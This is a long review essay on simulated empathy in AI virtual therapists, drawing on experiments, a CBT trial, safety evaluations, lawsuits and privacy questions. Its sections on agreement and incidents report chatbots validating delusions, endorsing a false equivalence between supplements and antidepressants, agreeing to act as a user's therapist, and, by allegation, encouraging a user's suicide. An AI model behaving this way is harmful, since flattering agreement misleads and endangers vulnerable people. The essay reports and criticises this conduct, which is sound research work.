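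People don't seem to notice the effort missing from AI empathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants how much effort had gone into written replies that were truthfully labelled as human or AI. In all four studies, participants rated the AI replies as having taken more effort, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. They also felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort.

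Some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, because the question makes little sense otherwise. But if they meant their answers literally, the result strengthens the case against simulated empathy in one respect. Perry argues that AI empathy lacks a signal of effort, yet these participants apparently received a false one.

### A caring face and a false belief

A third argument is that a caring face and voice can deceive people even when a notice on the screen says "I am an AI". On this view, people respond to a warm face or voice without deciding to, and part of their response is a sense that someone is concerned about them, which can persist after they read the notice. Designers know this and rely on it to make the program appealing. The argument concludes that this is deceptive because the designers knowingly create a false impression and rely on it.

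The early premises have some support. Most users of the relational version of Laura chose to tell her "I'll miss you", although she was plainly a cartoon. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on psychological harm from chatbots, says a central reason users see chatbots as human is that they tend to interpret simulated empathy as genuine responsiveness.

It is harder to defend the claim that this impression amounts to deception. Laura's users may just have been polite, or playing along as people do with a character in a novel. If a client would still feel comforted while keeping the truth firmly in mind, the comfort doesn't depend on a false belief. Experiments that vary what people are told about the source of a reply roughly test this.

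### The case for expressed empathy

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. They point out that people tire of empathising, often avoid doing it for strangers, and favour members of their own group. When they tried ChatGPT with prompts based on classic psychology experiments, it showed none of these tendencies. This was informal testing of one model, but the point about human fatigue is hard to dispute. A therapist may give less attention to the last client on Friday than to the first on Monday, while a program can respond with the same patience at any hour.

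Inzlicht and colleagues agree with the critics that hiding the source of the empathy is dishonest and manipulative. They also accept that tireless sympathy could make ordinary friends seem cold, and that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them. They disagree with the critics about whether openly artificial empathy is worth having.

Another defence is that therapy requires the client to feel understood but doesn't require the therapist to feel anything. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. By this definition, requiring a machine to share the feelings too would hold it to a stricter standard than a doctor.

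*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) sets different requirements for different uses. An AI care assistant may only need to be helpful, but the paper treats therapy as a setting where the patient must feel truly cared for. If a program correctly works out that a client is more relieved than sad about a divorce, the client is not far wrong to feel understood, but may well be wrong to feel cared for.

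How much this matters probably depends on what the client wants. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues distinguish wanting practical tools from wanting human connection. Someone who wants exercises for a fear of flying may lose little if the program doesn't care about them, but people who call crisis lines mainly want someone to talk to, according to research that Rubin and colleagues cite. Grodniewicz and Hohol suggest in *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) that the most important ingredient of the therapeutic relationship might be something a machine can provide more easily than empathy, such as support for the client's autonomy. If so, a virtual therapist could do much of its work without acting as if it cared.

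### Do human therapists simulate too?

Human therapists also manage their expressions. A therapist who is bored, or worried about a sick child at home, will still nod and speak warmly. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, note that health professionals may hold back some empathy to avoid burnout. If showing more feeling than one has is deceptive, human therapy involves a lot of deception.

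Comparing a program's attentive face to a tired therapist's works only for passing feelings. Few clients believe that their therapist feels a pang at every sad sentence. They are more likely to believe that the therapist wants them to get better and would act if they were in danger. A tired therapist's attentive look may exaggerate what they feel at that moment, but the belief it supports is usually true. A program's attentive face encourages the same belief, though the program is not known to have any concern for the client.

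Therapists are also answerable for what they do. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, published in November 2026, argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgement. The people who build a virtual therapist may care about its clients and be liable for its mistakes, but the client seems to be talking to someone else.

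### Chatbots compared with health professionals

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots and professionals. In 13 of them, raters found the chatbot significantly more empathic. The two exceptions concerned dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable figures gave a difference of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale.

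The review contains little evidence about talking to a virtual therapist. Every comparison used text. In one study patients heard the chatbot's answers aloud, but raters scored only the transcripts. Most raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. Only one study compared a chatbot with licensed mental health professionals.

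The human replies were not always a strong comparison either. In the best-known study, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, against 4.6% of physicians', but the physicians were answering strangers' questions on Reddit for free. Chatbots also wrote much longer answers. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathic than the professionals' answers, but its brief ones did not differ significantly. Some of the chatbots' advantage may therefore come from the real benefit of having time to write more, rather than from a special talent for empathy.

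### What an AI label changes

Raters in nearly all of those studies didn't know who had written each reply. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a complex situation in their lives, then gave them a written reply from a person or an AI, labelled correctly or incorrectly. AI replies made participants feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, these effects roughly cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI replies left people feeling about as heard as correctly labelled human ones.

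Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers varied only whether they were labelled as human or AI. Participants found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated replies labelled as human lower if they suspected that an AI had helped write them.

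*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that labeling a reply as AI or human affected participants' ratings most when the reply claimed to share their feelings or to care. When a reply only showed understanding, ratings were almost the same under either label. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even when they would get no reply, so they evidently wanted something other than better wording.

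People tend to rate advice as less empathetic when it is labeled as coming from an AI, though the size of the drop varies and can be fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with a human label on the same advice. A "human + AI" label lowered them by 0.26, so adding a human to the label made almost no difference.

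Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a human reply and an AI reply, and always labeled the source truthfully. Across four studies, participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. In the fourth study, participants wrote about their own lives, and the AI replies still scored 0.26 points higher for making them feel heard.

These ratings do not isolate the effect of the source, because participants rated only replies from sources they had chosen. Someone might choose AI for a problem at work and a person for a bereavement, which is harder to answer well. The human writers were mostly students and online volunteers. When the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some by trained crisis responders, the AI's advantage in how heard participants felt shrank from 0.84 points to 0.21.

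All of these experiments used written replies, mostly single ones. They suggest that people still get much of the comfort from a reply when they know an AI wrote it, so not all of that comfort depends on believing a person did. Knowing is most likely to weaken the sense that somebody shares the feeling or cares. None of the experiments tested whether people who read a label once keep it in mind during weeks of conversation.

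### The six-arm trial

The best test so far of whether the source of support matters in treatment is a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, October 2026). It randomised 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course, which included exercises in facing feared situations. Four of these also received written feedback on their homework about once a week, and the fifth got none. The sixth group was put on a waiting list.

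Ten psychology students near the end of their training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before sending it but never changed any.

The researchers told half of each feedback group the truth about the source and misled the other half. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. After treatment, they rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human):

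| Actual writer | What participants were told | People in group | Average guess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |

After nine weeks, the groups that took the course scored 13.64 points lower than the waiting group on a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire, a large effect (d = 1.23).

It is less clear whether human feedback was better than AI feedback. Participants with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance to call AI feedback "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, and they could not. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the estimated disadvantage was 3.12 points, also statistically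 uncertain. Depression, anxiety and reported negative effects did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

What participants were told had no detectable effect on their symptoms or the alliance. Before treatment, however, 74% of the people screened had rated the same treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. A stronger alliance predicted slightly lower anxiety later in treatment, but this result was exploratory and would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

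The trial is weak evidence that clients don't need to believe a human is helping them, mainly because the deception didn't work well. People who received AI feedback and were told it was human leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. Even those who were truthfully told that a human was writing to them were barely more than 50% confident that this was so. The researchers also asked only at the end, so the answers may not reflect what participants believed during treatment.

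Feedback itself may have added little in this course. The groups with feedback did no better than the self-help group, with an estimated difference of 0.96 points in favour of self-help and a wide confidence interval. If the messages hardly affected symptoms, it could hardly matter who wrote them. The trial stopped early, at 263 people instead of the planned 480, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups provided final anxiety scores. (Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI within the past three years.)

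When the researchers offered to reveal who had written the feedback, only about 20% of participants wanted to know. The others may not have minded, or they may have lost interest by then. All the participants had also consented to being misled, unlike users of an ordinary app.

The result applies to short written messages that a psychologist had approved. A virtual therapist that talks for half an hour, with a sympathetic face and no supervisor, could affect people quite differently.

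### What a voice and a face add

Written sympathy is partly a convention. When a bank's letter says "we are sorry to hear of your loss", few readers think anyone at the bank is grieving. But listeners take a catch in the voice as a sign of a feeling the speaker couldn't help showing. Montemayor and colleagues draw on a related point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a wince expresses pain rather than reporting it. A synthetic catch in the voice therefore imitates the kind of evidence people use to judge whether a statement is sincere, rather than making a statement that a disclaimer could correct.

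This evidence has some value when it comes from a person because people find it fairly hard to fake, but a speech synthesiser can easily produce it on every turn. Perry's point about effort therefore seems stronger for voice than for text, although nobody appears to have tested it for voice.

A face can also give a false impression of what the program perceives. Mind Companion has an expressive face but can't see the client's, so a client might cry silently and assume it had noticed. A client may also take one of Tessa's early nods to mean "I understood that", when the program has only detected speech. These are mistakes whatever one believes about machine minds, and a developer can correct them with a sentence such as "I can hear you, but I can't see you."

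Experiments that vary both the AI label and the presence of a voice or face are hard to find, and Wenger and colleagues list spoken and embodied empathy among the open questions. A lifelike voice might make people forget the label, which would reduce the penalty and increase the risk of deception. It might also seem eerie and increase the penalty. Because ratings of empathy can't show what people believe about the program, a good experiment would ask participants directly whether they thought it could see them, was sorry for them, and would think about them afterwards.

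Surveys of acceptance don't establish whether simulated empathy deceives people. For *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn (2026) asked 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the public about chatbots and human-looking avatars. The public was the most optimistic and clinicians the most sceptical. But respondents judged from descriptions and pictures, and a person can welcome an avatar without clearly understanding what it detects.

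### Honest designs

#### Plain disclosure

Disclosure has the best evidence of the available options. In text, it costs some perceived empathy, but correctly labelled AI replies still did about as well as correctly labelled human ones in Yin and colleagues' experiment. A developer who hides the source to protect the treatment therefore has a weak excuse. (Legal duties to disclose are a separate matter.)

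A notice at sign-up can't fully prevent deception if the program then says "my heart breaks for you" in a trembling voice. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician with feelings. "You never got to say goodbye to him, and that seems to be the hardest part" shows attention to what the client said without claiming to grieve.

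Rubin, Li and colleagues' results suggest that programs may lose little by this restraint. Labelling replies as AI hardly changed the perceived empathy of those that showed understanding, but reduced it for those that claimed shared feeling or concern. The claims that would be most misleading are therefore also the ones that lose most of their effect once users know they are talking to a program.

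#### Statements of uncertainty

A program that estimates emotion could also make clear how uncertain its estimates are. For example, it could ask "You sound tired, is that right?" instead of saying "I can hear how exhausted you are," so that the client knows the estimate is a guess and can correct it. Direct comparisons of the two wordings are hard to find. The nearest evidence is that users of PAIR valued its clarifying questions, but those questions were about events and feelings the users had described, not their tone of voice.

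Asking a client "You sound tired, is that right?" is honest only if the program has some basis for the guess. If its recogniser performs close to chance, the question still implies that the program has detected something, and a polite client may agree. Below some level of confidence, the program should leave out the guess and ask, "How are you feeling today?" It also shouldn't add "is that right?" to every estimate, because clients then couldn't tell a strong indication from a weak one.

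#### Deliberately non-human figures

An obviously non-human figure might remind clients that they are talking to a program, without repeated notices. It would not necessarily make the program less appealing, since students in an earlier experiment rated a virtual cat above a virtual doctor on every scale. However, that experiment measured what the students liked, not what they believed about the figure.

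A cat may even be a poor choice for this purpose, because most people think real cats have feelings and can become fond of their owners. Montemayor and colleagues discuss robot pets that reduce loneliness in people with dementia, and they object when the comfort depends on the person believing the robot is a living animal. An abstract shape or a voice with no figure would give clients less reason to imagine an inner life, although a shape with large eyes that fill with tears would bring the problem back.

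## Clinical harms from misreading and attachment

A virtual therapist can harm a client even if it is open about being a program. Many of its mistakes do little damage because the client notices them. If the program remarks that a client sounds tired, for example, a client who isn't tired will usually say so. Misreadings are more dangerous when they make a client seem to be doing better than they are, because nobody then has an obvious reason to look again.

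A virtual therapist can mistake a flat face for calm and a polite smile for improvement. It can also mistake agitation for enthusiasm, because both are high in arousal and voice models are better at detecting arousal than at telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. It may then encourage a client who talks very fast about everything they must finish tonight, when they need help slowing down. These errors are likely to affect people who are already ill, since depression, schizophrenia and some medicines change how much emotion people show.

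### How a wrong reading could hide a suicide risk

In this hypothetical case, a man with severe depression talks to a virtual therapist every week. Last week he was in tears. Today his face hardly moves, his voice is quiet and even, and he says, "I've stopped fighting it. I've sorted everything out, and they'll all be fine." The face recogniser returns "neutral", and the voice model returns low arousal and neutral valence. These results look like progress since last week, so the system adds "calmer, less distressed" to the language model's prompt. The reply is "You sound so much more at peace. What has helped?" The program then suggests meeting in two weeks instead of one.

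A counsellor would worry that the man had decided to die, and would ask him directly whether he was thinking about suicide. The program records an improvement without asking. Its notes then describe him as recovering, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next session.

The man's words were alarming by themselves, so here the voice and face made the program less safe than a text chatbot. Suppose the system scores risk from 0 to 1 on each channel, averages the scores, and alerts a person at 0.5. If the words score 0.6, the voice 0.2 and the face 0.1, the average is 0.3 and nobody gets an alert. If the system used the highest score instead, a calm face could never cancel worrying words, but there would be more false alarms. If each channel wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of sessions, independently of the others, the highest-score rule raises a false alarm in about 14%.

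Published cases of a virtual therapist missing a suicide risk in this way are hard to find, so the chain remains a hypothesis. The nearest evidence is that general chatbots can protect people less when they speak than when they type. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots the same distressed account of an injury from a fight, typed or in recordings by ten speakers. They counted how many of 30 replies did the following:

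| Chatbot | Advised medical care, typed | Advised medical care, spoken | Expressed empathy, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 22 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In speech, every chatbot offered sympathy more often than advice to see a doctor. The true drop in advice may be larger, because the printed examples of advice include Claude's remark that the injuries sounded concerning.

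Spoken replies are usually shorter, which leaves less room for advice. Lee and colleagues argue that length can't be the whole explanation, since GPT's spoken and typed replies had nearly the same median length. But GPT's spoken replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, and those without medical advice had a median of only 26, so brevity could explain much of GPT's drop in medical advice. Gemini supports their argument better, because a different Gemini model, used through the developer interface, advised medical care every time in about 45 words, so a short reply can include that advice.

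The test used a single story about a physical injury, and the researchers did not vary the emotion in the recordings, so it doesn't show that the chatbots misread anyone's voice.

### Agreement that makes things worse

An agent can also do harm when it reads the client correctly. DELTA's reward, for example, is highest when a reply's emotions match the client's, but a hopeless client doesn't need a hopeless reply. Agreeing with an anxious client can encourage avoidance. If the client dreads a party and the agent says staying home sounds sensible, the client feels better that night but may find the next party harder. If a client has a delusion of being followed, "It must be terrifying to be followed" is a kind reply, but it treats the belief as a fact. A therapist could acknowledge the fear and then ask what makes the client think someone is following them.

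Clinicians who took part in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) thought validation could help, but several said challenge had to follow at some point. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes how therapists use "calibrated mismatches", offering a different interpretation so that clients can see their own view as one among several.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research in which training models for warmth made them more likely to validate false beliefs. Recognising flattery may not protect users from it, since participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them still felt drawn in.

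The resulting mistakes can look like good counselling. In one example from *MHSafeEval* (2026), a simulated counsellor went along with the idea that herbal supplements were equivalent to antidepressants. Experts thought a client on medication could take this as approval to stop. *Can AI be your therapist?* (Raffio, 2026) describes a study in which 100 mental health professionals assessed chatbots' answers to real patients' questions. The answers often scored highly for empathy, but some of the empathic ones contained advice that could cross clinical boundaries.

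#### Training a counsellor not to confront

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested whether training against one fault produces its opposite in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people change habits such as drinking. When a client argues for staying the same, a counsellor can err by arguing back, which overrides the client, or by simply agreeing, which abandons the goal the client came with.

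Researchers trained three small open models to avoid confrontation, then had an LLM judge compare their replies with the untrained models' replies in 142 conversations. After training, all three kept less firmly to the client's goal, and only two became more attuned to the client.

Before training, the models gave in to the client in only 3% to 8.5% of sampled replies and confronted the client in 24% to 60%, so the results don't show that language models give in by default. The loss in keeping to the goal was also fairly small in absolute terms. One model averaged 2.92 out of 3 before training, and its trained versions stayed close to that. A prompt made the models more attuned without this loss, which suggests that developers should try prompting before they train a model to be gentler.

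#### Delusions in real chat histories

Agreement is especially risky when a client is losing touch with reality. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They gave each excerpt to newer models one user message at a time, and an LLM judge checked the replies for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

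The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, a high rate because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful passages. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, so only some newer models are much better.

A model that supports delusions less often doesn't necessarily discourage harm more often. Qwen3.5-9B supported delusions slightly less often than GPT-5.4, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 25.0% for the original chatbots. Small differences between models mean little, because the judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of .566).

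When Moore and colleagues lengthened the conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found signs that chatbots and users reinforced each other's delusional statements. In real conversations, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model fitted the conversations better when it let chatbots and users influence each other than when it let only users influence chatbots. However, events in the users' lives could have driven both sides' messages.

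#### Tests that used voice

The delusion tests used written conversations, but Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) used speech in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*. They wrote 38 conversations in which a user gradually confides in the model and finally asks it to be their therapist or to stay present in their life, for example by checking in every day. A synthetic voice read the user's lines to OpenAI's gpt-realtime, which answered aloud in one version and in text in the other.

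The model accepted the final request in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones. The difference is only two conversations, so there is no sign that speaking made it more likely to accept. It is more worrying that the model accepted so often in both, because a general-purpose model that agrees to be someone's therapist may be taking on a role it can't fulfill.

At the final request, its speech was shorter, faster, lower-pitched and quieter than in the first three turns. Kim and colleagues treat this as a signal that a transcript would miss. But the first turns were mostly requests for information, so the change of subject may explain the change in delivery. Both versions also received the user's words as sound, so the experiment can't show whether hearing distress makes a model more agreeable. Similar tests with video are hard to find.

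### Voice, loneliness and dependence

Clients can also become so attached to an agent that they find it hard to stop using it. Cavalera and colleagues point out that human therapy aims to make clients less dependent on the therapist over time, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested whether a voice adds to this risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the same experiment, reports that 2,539 people joined and 981 completed it. Participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and wording. The researchers also assigned them personal, non-personal or open-ended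 conversations.

At equal daily use, people with either voice did slightly better than people with text. These are regression coefficients, and a negative number means less than with text:

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People with the engaging voice also tended to spend slightly more time with others, but the difference was not significant.

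Across all conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The advantages of voice faded as daily use rose. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

The researchers did not set how long people used the chatbot each day, so people who became lonelier during the month may have turned to it more. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. If longer use does cause harm, a voice could add to it by keeping people talking, and the comparison at equal use would then make voice look safer than it is.

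Across all groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or something else may have caused either change.

The experiment found that people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were more dependent at the end, while people who thought it recognised their troubles and expressed concern socialised more. These findings are only correlations, and the experiment did not compare chatbots with and without emotion sensing. They still give developers another reason not to let a program claim that it shares a client's feelings.

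#### Later studies

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives firmer evidence about cause, because its randomised trials of 3,534 people varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour a model showed towards users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, so making a very effusive agent somewhat less effusive could increase attachment.

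The studies that lasted a year are observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the second survey measured all three at once, so it can't rule out that unhappy people withdrew from others first and then turned to chatbots.

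*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. In that experiment, social and emotional use of AI had raised attachment but not dependence. Using AI for emotional purposes explained more of the link between people's earlier motives and later problematic use than frequency of use did.

This result may be partly due to the questionnaire, which counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. A virtual therapist is meant to relieve anxiety, so its clients could score higher than other users even if it was helping them.

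### What is known about actual incidents

Chat logs such as those in DelusionEval document what chatbots wrote to people who later reported harm, but they can't show how those people would have fared without a chatbot. Plaintiffs make stronger claims about cause, but filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that those claims are true.

*Gavalas v. Google* is the case that most directly involves emotion sensing. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after using Gemini for about two months. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports his father's allegations that Gemini professed love for him, sent him on armed missions and encouraged him to die. Gavalas often talked to it through Gemini Live, a voice interface designed to detect emotion in the user's voice and respond with similar emotion. According to The Decoder, the dangerous escalation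 began after he started using Gemini Live and upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a feature called "affective dialog" for detecting and responding to emotion.

The timing doesn't show that emotion sensing played a part. The model and the interface changed at about the same time, Google had made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent that August, and Gavalas was going through a difficult divorce. The most disturbing passages Chow quotes from the complaint are also harmful as text, whatever the program detected in Gavalas's voice.

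Google told Chow that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The company said the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play and conceded that its models are not perfect. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the case was still at an early stage in April 2026, and Google had not yet filed an answer. The page records no ruling on the allegations.

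Other cases offer even less evidence about emotion sensing. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) summarises a suit that its lawyers helped file in November. They allege that Gemini diagnosed a 13-year-old with severe disorders and helped her plan her suicide, without alerting her parents or school. The summary describes thousands of messages a month and doesn't mention voice or a camera. Chow reports that after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company denied liability and argued that he had "misused" ChatGPT.

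Moore and colleagues note that 42 US states have demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". These demands show official concern, but they do not establish what caused any particular death.

### Clients with no other care

Supporters of virtual therapists reply that the realistic alternative is often no therapist. Demand is high. In a survey cited by Suh and colleagues, about one in five US adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice. But some of these people have other care, and more than a third of psychologists report having patients who use AI in addition to therapy.

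Trials with waiting lists give better evidence. Cavalera and colleagues describe one with 210 patients in which a month with a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders more than waiting did. In another, with 60 people, 93% of the chatbot group entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. This suggests that talking to a chatbot does not always keep people from seeking help.

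The evidence from places with very little care is weaker. Among 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones, those who received daily chatbot support improved, but less than those who received three hours of psychotherapy a week. The study had no untreated group, so some of the women in the chatbot group might have improved without it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Self-reports can't establish how many lives the app saved, but it would be wrong to ignore them. The paper also describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The human pairs had briefly met beforehand, which may have helped. For people who are mainly lonely, another person may be a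 realistic alternative even where therapists are scarce.

Widening access to care is a reason to offer a program, but not necessarily one that reads faces, because a program without a camera can reach just as many people. Clients with no other care also have nobody else to notice if the program misreads them.

### Testing the safeguards

Escalation to a human requires a program to detect a crisis and a person to respond. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a test of detection on 1,800 simulated text messages that two clinicians had labelled and reviewed. A detected crisis may still get no response, however. According to the Gavalas complaint, his messages triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags at Google, but nobody restricted his account or intervened. A better test would measure how many clients in danger reach a person, and how quickly.

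The evidence for session limits is indirect. Fang and colleagues linked longer daily use to worse outcomes, and Moore and colleagues found worse replies after longer histories, but neither team tested a limit. The first finding points to limiting daily minutes, and the second to limiting how much history the program uses. A daily cap won't help much if the program reloads months of old messages each time, and someone whose history is cleared can still talk all night. A sudden cut-off could also hurt users, since Suh and colleagues cite research in which people felt distress and rejection after disruptions to their relationship with an AI companion. Warnings are gentler, but Cavalera and colleagues say they don't reliably prevent excessive use.

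PAIR came closest to testing whether a program should ask before acting on an inferred emotion. When users rated its understanding at 4 or lower out of 7, it invited them to correct it. But Quan and colleagues hid the emotion estimates from users and did not compare this design with one that never asked, so the study can't show whether asking first prevents unsuitable replies. Asking also has a limit in a crisis, because a client may deny having suicidal thoughts, so a denial shouldn't switch off the other checks.

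Researchers often exclude high-risk clients, and the PAIR study excluded anyone in treatment. This protects participants but leaves little evidence about the people most likely to come to harm, and it doesn't test whether exclusion makes a product safer. A client may conceal a risk at sign-up or become suicidal a month later. Exclusion also helps only if the client can get care elsewhere, and clients often try the program because they can't.

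## Emotional data, consent and the law

A client who types to a chatbot leaves a record of what they chose to write. A virtual therapist with a camera and a microphone can also keep recordings of the client's face and voice, the room behind them and anyone who walks through it. At 30 frames a second, a 50-minute video session produces 90,000 images.

The system then adds its own records, which may include valence and arousal scores for every second, a flag wherever the voice and face readings differ, and a risk score for the session. The client never stated any of this and may not know it exists. The student who said "I'm fine" could have "low arousal, possible sadness" on file a moment later. Such entries are often wrong, and more often for some groups than for others, but storing them as numbers makes them look like measurements.

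### Where the recordings go

One advantage to the client of keeping the raw recordings is that someone can check the emotion estimates against them. If the file labels the client angry but the client remembers squinting at small print, the video will show the squint. But recordings also allow analyses that nobody foresaw when the client consented. A later owner of the recordings could use a new model to screen a session recorded five years earlier for signs of depression. And if a recording leaks, the client cannot change their face as they could a password.

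A developer who keeps only the estimates avoids most of this but loses the evidence, so "anger, 0.8" stays in the file and nobody can check what produced it. Estimates also take up so little space that storage costs give a company no reason to delete them. One pair of scores per second for 50 minutes comes to 3,000 pairs, or about 24 kilobytes. Removing the client's name may not make the data anonymous. *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* reports that the features models use to estimate valence and arousal can carry information about who the person is.

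The third option is to process everything on the client's own device. *MindMirror* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes such a system for people who work at computers. It offers support when they feel stuck and is not meant as therapy. When the user starts a check, the program captures one camera frame, assigns it an emotion label and deletes the frame. The user can confirm, change or ignore the label. A language model on the same machine then suggests three steps, and the labels and notes stay in local files that the user can edit or delete.

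MindMirror's optional speech feature may send audio to an outside company, which Luo and colleagues say the interface should disclose. They therefore call the system "local-first" rather than fully offline. They recommend a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, which few people seeking counselling will own. Local storage protects records from the company, but not from a partner or parent who uses the same computer.

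Six people tried the system for about half an hour each. They agreed that the local design increased their trust (4.67 out of 5) and that being able to correct the label gave them more control (4.50). But correcting it may give users less control than they thought, because the prompt template has separate fields for the user's confirmed state and the program's original guess, so a rejected label can still influence the reply.

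### Agreeing to talk and agreeing to be analysed

People control much of what they disclose in a conversation by choosing their words. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, for example, may have decided not to discuss their week. Software that infers sadness from the voice takes away some of that control, and a person who agrees to the conversation has not thereby consented to the inference.

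People who go to therapy expect a counsellor to read their face and voice, which is a fair argument for letting an app do the same. The argument is weaker for storing a score for every second, training a model on the scores or passing them to a new owner, because clients wouldn't expect a counsellor to do those things. Clients also can't give informed consent to an inference that nobody can make yet. And if the app is the only care available, a single "I agree" button that covers everything leaves them little real choice.

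A better design would request separate consent for using the camera, estimating emotion, keeping the estimates and using them for training. The conversation should still work if the client refuses all four. Clients should be able to turn off emotion estimates from the voice but leave the microphone on, since the program needs it to pick up their words.

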